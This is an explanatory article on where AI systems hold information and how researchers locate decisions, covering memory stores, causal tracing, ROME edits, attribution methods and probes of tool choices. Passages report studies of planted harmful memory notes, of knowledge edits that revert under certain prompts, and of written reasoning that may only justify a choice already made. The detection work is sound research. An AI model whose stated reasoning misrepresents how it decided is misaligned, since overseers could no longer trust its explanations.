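# Stored information in AI systems and the difficulty of locating their decisions

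## Where an AI system keeps information and what it means to locate a decision

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. AI assistants are larger systems that contain such a model. A chat assistant passes the conversation to the model and shows the user its output. An *agent* runs the model in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a booking service, so it can take an action, receive the result and continue. Many of these systems also keep notes after a conversation ends.

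Information that shapes an AI system's action can sit in several places at once. Someone who wants to know why the system acted as it did, such as an engineer after a fault or a user with a complaint, has to find out which places held the relevant information. They also have to find out which of those places changed what the system did, which is usually harder.

### The parts of the system

The *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that define the model. They are the same for every user and change only when the developer retrains or edits the model. *Parametric memory*, a lesson for general readers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the factual knowledge in the weights as a side effect of learning to predict text. A model can answer from its weights alone whether satay usually contains peanuts, but not what a particular user said last week.

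*Activations* are the temporary numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Some of them, the key-value states, let the model refer back to earlier tokens while it handles later ones. Computing them takes time and money, so providers save a copy, called a prompt cache, for reuse. According to OpenAI, the cache holds the key-value numbers and not the tokens themselves, and a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same text. For its current models, OpenAI keeps an entry for at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours for a higher price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of five minutes and an option of one hour, after which the company deletes the entry.

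Nobody reads the cache as text, but it can leak a little information. OpenAI warns that one user of an application could submit guesses and watch for cache hits to learn whether someone else had already sent the same text, and it lets developers separate users to prevent this. Microsoft does not share caches between subscriptions to Azure, its cloud service. The cache matters less for explaining an action than its name suggests, because the application still has to supply the text, and the model would otherwise recompute the saved numbers from that text.

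The *context* is everything the model can read during one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory and counts the response as part of it. The context also includes text the user doesn't see. OpenAI's requests begin with a hidden message containing the company's own instructions, followed by tool definitions, instructions from the developer who built the application, and then the conversation with its tool results. The model by itself retains nothing between calls, so the application resends the history each time or has the provider store it.

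When a task outgrows the context, *compaction* replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude summarises the older turns, either when the developer requests it or when the conversation reaches a set length. The developer can keep recent turns word for word, and can replace the standard summarising prompt if the summary omits something a later turn needs. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next run. The company calls this item opaque and not intended for people to interpret. An investigator with a complete log of an application that uses OpenAI's version would still find a block that no one outside the provider could read.

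A *memory store* is a set of files or a database outside the model that keeps information between calls or conversations. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files. The model can request that the application create, view, edit, rename or delete a file, and the application carries out the request on storage that its developer controls. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which covers the company's coding agent, distinguishes instruction files that the user writes from notes that Claude writes after corrections. Claude's notes are *derived memory*, which means entries the model made from earlier material, such as a summary or an extracted fact.

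Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (October 2026) recommends preventing a model from saving its own output directly. The agent nominates a fact, a separate policy layer decides whether to keep it, and a memory service stores it. In Microsoft's example of the danger, an engineering lead once mentions a target date of December 15, and the assistant saves it. The official schedule moves to November 18, and a week later the assistant answers "December 15" from its note.

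*Retrieval* selects entries from the store and puts them into the context. Some systems search the store and insert the best matches. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model requests a file and receives its text as a tool result, and the provider automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory first. Tools send the system's output to the outside world and return results, which are also added to the context.

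| Part | How long it lasts | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or edits the model | The developer, through training | Nobody directly; researchers, by experiment |
| Activations | One computation | The running model | Whoever runs the model, with special methods |
| Cache of activations | Minutes to about a day | The provider's servers | Nobody as text |
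| Context | One call, unless the application supplies it again | User, developer, provider, tools | The developer, except for the provider's hidden text |
| Compaction summary | Until a later summary replaces it or the task ends | The model, or the developer's own summariser | The developer, unless the provider encrypts it |
| Memory store | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | The model by request, the developer, often the user | The developer, and the user if the product shows it |
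| Retrieved entry | As long as it stays in the context | A search rule, or the model through a tool call | The developer, if the application logs it |
| Record left by a tool | As long as the outside service keeps it | The agent, through the tool | The outside service |

Surveys classify memory in AI systems differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts memory by form into token-level (text and similar units), parametric (weights) and latent (internal states), and by function into factual, experiential and working memory. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts the cache and the activations as parametric memory along with the weights, and treats memory outside the model and memory for an agent's self-improvement as separate categories. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) classifies memory by how long it lasts, what it consists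 of and who controls it. The surveys' disagreement over the cache is only about labels. The divisions in the table are the useful ones for an investigator because they determine what evidence exists after the fact.

### An allergy on its way to a booking

Suppose that in March a user planning a trip with an assistant types, "I have a severe nut allergy, peanuts included, so nothing fried in peanut oil." The sentence is now in the context, and for a few minutes the cache holds numbers that the model computed from it. When the conversation grows long, compaction reduces its first half to "User is planning four days in Lisbon; nut allergy." Before the session ends, the model writes "Dietary: allergic to nuts" to the user's profile.

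In September the user opens a new conversation and asks for a table on Friday. Retrieval adds the profile line to the context. The model compares restaurants, drawing on its weights for what each cuisine tends to contain. It then calls the booking tool and reserves a table for two at a fish restaurant, with "no nuts" in the field for special requests.

By then, four pieces of text about the allergy have existed, not counting the booking, and they do not match. The first summary left out the severity and the peanut oil, and later steps could not recover them. Changing one copy also does not update the others. If the user writes in June that a doctor has ruled out peanuts, the profile line won't change unless some part of the system rewrites it.

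### What "where is the decision?" can mean

Someone who asks where the decision to write "no nuts" came from may want to know where the system *stored* the allergy. Those places are the March transcript (if anyone kept it), the summary, the profile line, and the copy in September's context.

An investigator may want to know where the allergy can be read, which can differ from where it is stored. An encrypted summary stores the allergy, but the investigator can't read it there. Activations can be readable without being a lasting store. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from activations, and it might detect the allergy at the moment of the booking. That would show the information was available to the model, but the model might still have made the booking on other grounds.

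Or they may want to know *what would have to change for the action to change*. The profile line is the obvious candidate, but perhaps the fish restaurant was simply the nearest one with a free table, and the model would have booked it for anybody. Information that doesn't mention nuts can also matter in this sense. Without the standing instruction to look at the memory directory, the model might never have opened the profile, and the "no nuts" would be missing. The *operative context* is the information that actually guides an action, as distinct from everything the system has stored.

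The answer also depends on how finely one describes the action. Removing the profile line might delete only the special request and leave the choice of restaurant unchanged. In that case, the system made the request to the kitchen because of the line, but would have chosen the same restaurant without it.

### The counterfactual test

The third question has a standard test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces it to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a definition in 1973. An event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and most of the difficulties described below come from cases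 of causation without it.

Applied to an AI system, the *counterfactual test* changes or removes one item, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Models often choose their words partly at random, so one run proves little. Let v(S) be the share of runs that end in a nut-safe booking when the context contains the set of notes S, and let M be the full set. The effect of note i is then

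v(M) − v(M without i).

Researchers call this leave-one-out. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the first stage of a method for finding harmful notes in an agent's memory. The method freezes the set of retrieved notes before removing any. Otherwise retrieval might replace the removed note with another, and the two contexts being compared would differ by more than one note.

Replacing an item is often more informative than deleting it. Changing "allergic to nuts" to "allergic to shellfish" isolates the effect of the specific allergy named in the note. It would miss any part of the system that responds to allergies in general, since both versions mention one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point about experiments inside a model, where a positive result concerns only the difference between the two texts the experimenter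 chose.

### Two notes, and how the test goes wrong

Let the context contain two notes, A and B, and suppose that without either of them the booking is never nut-safe.

In one version, A is the profile line "allergic to nuts" and B is a note from an earlier trip, "asked the hotel for a nut-free breakfast because of the allergy". Either is enough for a safe booking. If only A is removed, the booking is still safe, so the effect of A is 1 − 1 = 0. The effect of B is 0 for the same reason. The test shows no effect for either note, although removing both would make the booking unsafe.

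In another version, A reads "has the same allergy as her sister" and B reads "the sister is allergic to nuts". The booking succeeds only if both notes are present, so each has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. The two effects add up to 2, twice the notes' combined effect. An example in *TracLLM* (2025), a study of tracing answers back to texts in a long context, seems to have the same structure. A model concludes that "Alice is taller than Charlie" from two relevant texts among many irrelevant ones. One text might contain the fact that Alice is taller than Bob, and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie.

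The table below adds a third version, in which each note independently raises the chance of a safe booking by half.

| | Either note suffices | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with neither note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v with A only, or B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one from both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of adding one to neither | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
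| Share of each, averaged over orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The one-at-a-time effects add up to the right total only in the third version. Where removing notes one at a time from a full context underestimates the total, adding them one at a time to an empty context overestimates it, and vice versa, so running both tests distinguishes the three versions. The two tests are not enough in every case. If there are three notes and any two suffice, removing one from the full context changes nothing, and neither does adding one to an empty context.

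A more thorough remedy is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is calculated by adding the notes one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change, and averaging the credits over all possible orders. If either note suffices, the first one added gets 1 and the other gets 0, while if both are needed, the second gets the 1. Each note comes first in half the orders, so its average is 0.5 in both cases. The shares always sum to the total effect, but they are identical in all three columns, so one cannot tell from a share of 0.5 whether a note was a spare or indispensable. Telling these apart requires the interaction, v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which Yang and colleagues also estimate.

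The main theorem concerns harmful redundancy. Suppose two notes both wrongly record that the user has outgrown the allergy, and either one alone lowers the quality of the booking by Δ. Deleting one leaves the other in force, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and an engineer who tested the notes by deleting them one at a time would conclude that neither was harmful. The averaged share assigns −Δ/2 to each note.

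Yang and colleagues planted harmful notes in ten collections of notes from long dialogues. Their method found 85.9% of the planted notes and restored the correct result in 82.3% of cases, a recovery rate 25.5 percentage points higher than that of leave-one-out. They could check their findings because they knew which notes they had planted, whereas an investigator of a real failure has no such list. They also stress that how much harm a note does depends on the query, the set of retrieved notes and the model, and the same note may be essential to the next task. Their method therefore hides a note only for the current query and does not change the store.

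Averaging requires many runs of the agent. Twenty notes have more than a million subsets, so in practice one samples some orders. Yang and colleagues prove an error bound under which about 335 random orders are enough to estimate all twenty shares to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. This can mean running the agent on about 6,400 different contexts. The bound is a worst case, so fewer orders may be enough, but it doesn't account for randomness in the runs themselves.

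Leave-one-out has the same problem when the items are whole agents working as a team. In one case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference method credits three roles with 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gives them 0, 8 and 0, missing the first role's contribution entirely. Duplicating every agent makes the problem worse, because when one copy is removed, the other can still do its work.

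Even if each item in a chain depends on the one before it, the last may not depend on the first. The allergy reached the booking through a message, a summary and a profile line, so whether the booking depended on the message has to be tested directly, not just link by link. Mueller shows why with a standard philosophical example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, yet the hiker would also have survived had there been no boulder. Something similar could happen in an agent. An old draft proposes a satay bar, a check against the profile rejects it, and the agent books the fish restaurant, which it would have booked even without the draft.

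### The same failures inside a model

Like notes, a model's internal components can also substitute for one another or depend on one another, and researchers who test them one at a time by overwriting activations get the same misleading zeros and double counts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first case as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate. Breaking one part of a working computation shows whether that part was necessary, and finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Restoring one part of a broken computation shows whether that part was sufficient, so it finds the OR gate's inputs and misses the AND gate's.

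Real models contain at least partial substitutes. In some experiments, when researchers disabled a component, a backup component that had been doing little took over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling the original component then shows only about 30% of its true importance, so the test understates that importance but still detects it.

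It is less clear how often the substitution is complete. Mueller (2024) points out that redundancy is common in neural networks, since engineers can remove many parts of a trained network with little loss of performance. But Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated full, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that parallel causes usually add up, so each can still be detected. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined breaking with restoring to sort the connections inside language models into AND gates, OR gates and "adders". They found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that a task requires. The gates are an idealisation, since a connection can count as redundant even if removing it changes the output negligibly. Most methods for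 mapping a model's internals rely on breaking alone, and by their analysis those methods recover an OR gate only partly or not at all, so a component that scores zero in such a test may still be performing the function.

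## A single fact stored in a model's weights

A language model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" continues with "Paris". It doesn't need a note or document to supply the answer, so the answer must come from its weights. This is one of the simplest cases of stored information in an AI system, since it involves one fact and one word of output, and researchers can inspect the model and rerun it as often as they like. Even so, they know only roughly which part of a model recalls such facts, and they can't identify the weights that hold this one.

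### Causal tracing

A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for every token. Two components add to that state. *Attention* brings in information from other tokens, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, a small network within the layer) works on one token at a time. For token i at layer l,

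h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l),

where h is the hidden state, a is the contribution of attention and m is that of the MLP. Each layer therefore adds to the earlier result and does not replace it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same sentence:

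1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the *restored run*, they add the noise again but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The computation then continues from there.

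The *indirect effect* of that hidden state is the amount of probability it brings back:

IE = P(Paris, corrupted but with the state restored) − P(Paris, corrupted).

The *total effect* is the full drop in probability, P(Paris, clean) − P(Paris, corrupted). Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.40 after restoring one state. The total effect is then 0.85, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.35.

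Across 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. For the Eiffel Tower, this is the end of "Tower", the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. States just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from them.

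The MLPs seemed to have more effect than attention at the subject's name. Restoring MLP contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues restored early hidden states but held the later MLP contributions at their corrupted values, the early states lost their effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

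### Writing "Rome" over "Paris"

Causal tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights at the same site store the fact by trying to change it there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The table takes in a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value v, another list that represents facts about the subject.

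To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers first obtain the key by running the model on several short texts that end in the tower's name and averaging the MLP's internal activations. They then search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when the MLP outputs it. A penalty discourages values that would change what kind of thing the model takes the tower to be. Finally, they replace W with

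W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v\* − Wk) = v\*, so the new table returns the new value for the tower. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other entries small. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

The edited model also used the new fact when responding to related prompts. On the project's website, Meng and colleagues show it treating the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travel from Berlin, and suggesting places in Rome when prompted about what is nearby. In a test of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases for the original wording and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely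 in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

The edits were narrower than a person's change of mind would be, because they worked in only one direction. Linking a landmark to its city did not link the city to the landmark. Still, editing worked best on average at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one specific place.

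An edit of this kind may be easier to locate than the original fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one form can help identify the layer that was changed. An investigator might then find where an engineer wrote "Rome" without learning where training had stored "Paris".

### Tracing does not show which layer to edit

The results of tracing and editing agreed on average across many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is strong than at layers where it is weak.

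They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at different layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, starting from the unedited model each time, and scored the edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

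rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved an average score of 99%. At that layer, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly *harder* to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

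Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect explained another 0.1 percentage points of the variation.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held with other measures of success, other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained. In a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to produce the true answer despite noise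 on the subject, the tracing effect still added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues interpret tracing and editing as measuring different things. Tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact during a run, while an editing experiment shows where changing the weights can best alter the answer. Hase and colleagues do not reject tracing, and still credit it with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. ROME does work better on average at that token than at others.

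Writing "Rome" at layer 6 can work even if the model stores "Paris" at layer 17. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because layers add to one another's results, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also saw a problem with this hypothesis. Later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage, so it should matter where a fact enters the computation.

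### Several routes to the same answer

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a subject before the model could give the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, with 2,000 prompts for each.

One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The researchers first find the layer where the model finishes processing the name. They copy the name's state at some layer into all higher layers, so that those layers can't process it further, and look for the earliest layer at which the answer is still "German". Here, that is layer 9.

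The researchers then check which layers up to that point are necessary. They run a second prompt, about Bill Gates, which leads to the answer "English". Then they pass Merkel's representation directly from one layer to a later one and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. If the answer is still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. The search always takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the example, a jump from the input to layer 5 fails, so the search jumps to layer 4 and then from layer 4 to layer 8.

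On average, Llama finished processing the subject by layer 4.6 and Qwen by layer 8.0. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input as one, so no single layer retrieved the fact. At least one layer was skipped in 78.6% of Qwen's paths but only 33.1% of Llama's, so "non-contiguous" describes Llama less well.

When the search continued past the layer where processing normally finished, it found a different working path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, averaging 9.5 and 10.5 steps, and ended much deeper, at about layers 14 and 18. For roughly a third of prompts in each model, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative still produced the right answer.

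They also tested whether the finished representation of the subject was enough by itself. The table shows how often each intervention made the model miss the correct answer.

| Intervention on the subject's representation | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with another subject's once the path is complete | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
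| Keep only the finished version, with another subject's in all earlier layers | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Put the finished version into the path's layers and all higher ones | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Put the finished version into every layer | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The finished representation was nearly always necessary, but often not sufficient. Later tokens sometimes also need information from the subject's intermediate states. In about half of Llama's primary paths, at least one layer had to pass such information along before the path was complete. So even in a single run, the fact may not be located in any one activation.

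Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain why edits can work at sites other than the traced one. If the model must transform the subject's representation several times, an edit can change the answer by interfering with any of those steps, whether or not that step contains the fact. Similarly, someone could misdirect a letter by changing the address at any sorting office on its route, without knowing where the sender wrote it.

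The study does not establish whether the alternative paths matter in ordinary use, because the researchers had to force the model onto them. They acknowledge that the paths might be useless remnants of training. The depth of the paths depended on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the subject's own earlier state instead of another subject's activations, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9, though their length hardly changed. The search was not exhaustive and probably missed other paths.

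The backup components described earlier, by contrast, take over without a researcher setting up the route. Hochman and colleagues cite two examples of this self-repair. Wang and colleagues (2022) found backups among the attention components of GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar response to damage, which they called the "hydra effect" after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

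### Edits that come undone

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit *superficial* if the model passes the usual tests by giving the new answer to a plain prompt, but returns to the old answer when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of opening text: an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. For the Eiffel Tower, the question might be "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

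The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and PMET and AlphaEdit are later methods in the same line of work.

| Editing method | New answer to the plain prompt | Old answer after a summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
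| PMET | 95–100% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases that had already shown the problem, so these figures do not measure how often edits fail in general. Because the opening text also contains the old answer, the model may sometimes copy it from there instead of recalling it from the weights.

Their experiments inside the model suggest how an old answer survives. When the misleading text was present, the edited information built up more weakly at the last token of the subject. Then, at the end of the sentence, some attention components in later layers added information about the old answer, and interventions on those components linked them causally to the reversal. ROME edits an MLP and does not change these components. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that other methods had supposedly made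 to forget information.

### The case for a concentrated region

Recall is still more likely to happen in some parts of a model than in others. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) gave the original finding a demanding test by tracing facts in a different type of model. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of its answer and fills them in over several steps, using text on both sides of each blank. It might not process facts in the same place as a model that works from left to right.

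Park and Jo compared two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, with conventional models of similar size. In all four, the effects were concentrated in the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Two other methods, one that disabled MLPs and one based on gradients, supported the same location. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident.

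Park and Jo restored a group of neighbouring layers each time, because restoring the contribution of a single layer does little. They located a stretch of the model that handles many facts, and an investigator could not use it to find "Paris" in particular. The researchers chose the best layers for editing by trying out edits, and these layers overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly. Even at a good location, edits in the diffusion models became much less reliable when the new answer was several tokens long, until the researchers also optimised them for partly filled-in answers.

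Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, found concentration at a finer scale. They replaced the dense activity of MLPs with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and mapped how these influenced the answer. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, over 75% of the selected features were at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the subject. This is strong evidence about which tokens the model handles a fact at, but it does not locate the fact in a single layer.

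Hochman and colleagues' findings are compatible with such a region. The primary paths in their study ended early in the model, and earlier work had also found that subjects are processed in the early and middle layers. The evidence therefore suggests that models usually process facts about a subject in a shared region, that several layers contribute to each fact, and that many facts can also be retrieved by other routes.

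### Training experience into the weights

The facts discussed so far entered the weights before anyone used the model. A system could also keep learning after release, by training on its conversations or on the results of its work. Most deployed systems don't, according to S&P Global, and their apparent learning usually comes from material in the prompt.

At least one company, the startup Datawizz, brought such a product to market in 2026. On January 29, it launched a feature that automates model updates using data from customers' live applications, according to BriefGlance's *Datawizz Aims to End Stagnant AI with Continuous Learning* (2026). Writer has "self-evolving models" that periodically absorb short-term insights into their weights, according to its investor Radical Ventures. Trajectory wants to help companies regularly train their products on interactions with real users, according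 to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, which adds that technology companies have generally struggled to build products that learn from their mistakes in real time.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, explain why developers might want this. Notes help only when the system retrieves them, whereas a change to the weights is always present. The difference could matter for tasks that combine familiar ideas in new ways. Suppose there are k ideas, and a model with fixed weights gets at most a share α of unseen pairs right, whatever examples it retrieves. To reach an overall accuracy of t, where t is higher than α, it needs stored examples of at least

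(t − α) / (1 − α) × k(k − 1)/2

pairs. With 100 ideas, α = 0.6 and t = 0.9, that is about 3,700 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Training could need far fewer examples if a simple rule governs the combinations. The advantage disappears if the model can work out the rule from examples in its context, and Xu and colleagues have not demonstrated it in a leading model.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama 3.1 8B invented facts by training adapters, which are small added matrices, in different parts of the model. The model answered direct and reworded questions correctly 32.4% of the time with adapters in only the early layers, 52.1% with adapters in only the late layers, and 89.6% with adapters in all layers. In this model and four others, training the late layers also carried facts over to new kinds of questions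 better than training the early layers did. The region where tracing finds recall is therefore not necessarily where training most easily adds a fact. A developer who wants the best learning also has reason to train every layer, which leaves an investigator no small region to search. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading their results as evidence of isolated modules.

If an assistant had learned the nut allergy from the earlier example in this way, there would be no profile line to read. An engineer could find out which update changed the booking by comparing versions of the model saved before and after each one. But an update may include thousands of conversations. To test whether a particular conversation changed the booking, the engineer would have to repeat the training without it, and other conversations might have taught the model the same thing.

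Correcting the model would be difficult too. An edit might work for a plain question about the allergy but fail when a restaurant review precedes it. Making many corrections one after another can also damage the whole model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits, with sharp losses in both the edits and general language ability. Applying 10,000 edits together still worked. The paper derives a way to make successive edits mathematically equivalent to a joint one, so this problem may be solvable, but an engineer would still need to find out which facts need correcting.

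Mistakes would also spread further than they do from one user's memory store, because a false lesson in shared weights can affect everyone. Xu and colleagues warn that harmful training data may be harder to inspect and reverse than a harmful database entry. They recommend recording the origin of every experience used for training, keeping earlier versions of the model, and blocking updates that make it perform worse. They would keep personal and temporary information outside the weights and put lasting changes into separate adapters that a developer can switch off. If each user had an adapter, an engineer could again run a simple counterfactual test by repeating the booking without it. But this would remove everything the system had learned from that user, so the test could not isolate the effect of the allergy.

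## A tool choice made by a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers or acts. Suppose a user types "play Baby Shark", and the model's only tool sets the volume. The model might write a paragraph about the request and the tool, then reply that it can't play songs. Its activations may already have indicated, before it started writing, that it wouldn't call the tool. In that case the paragraph only justifies the choice, even though in a log it looks like the place where the model made it.

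In the Eiffel Tower example, researchers asked which part of a model supplied one word. For a tool choice, they also have to ask when the model made it. The log contains an explanation if the written reasoning produced the choice. But if the model chose before it wrote the reasoning, the evidence was in the activations, which are gone once the computation ends.

### How probes and steering work

To train a *linear probe*, researchers run the model on many prompts. For each one they save the hidden state x at a particular layer and token, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, and record whether the model went on to call a tool (y = 1) or not (y = 0). They then search for a list of numbers w such that

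p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

is close to 1 when y = 1 and close to 0 when y = 0. Finally, they test the probe on prompts it was not trained on.

A common score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Because a model may not use everything that a probe can read, researchers follow up with *steering*. They average the hidden states of the two groups of prompts and take the difference,

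v = (mean state before a tool call) − (mean state before no tool call),

and then add it to the model's hidden state h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. Like causal tracing, this is a counterfactual test on activations, but it adds a general direction instead of restoring a saved state.

### Signs of an early choice

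Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The requests came from two collections, When2Call and BFCL, and only some of them needed one of the available tools. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early reading matched the final one in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the reasoning changed the outcome or the early probe was wrong.

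The steering experiment used 100 new requests for each direction and measured how many choices flipped. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength, with reasoning switched on.

| Model and collection | Tool calls removed | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

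The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. No choices flipped, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the disturbance.

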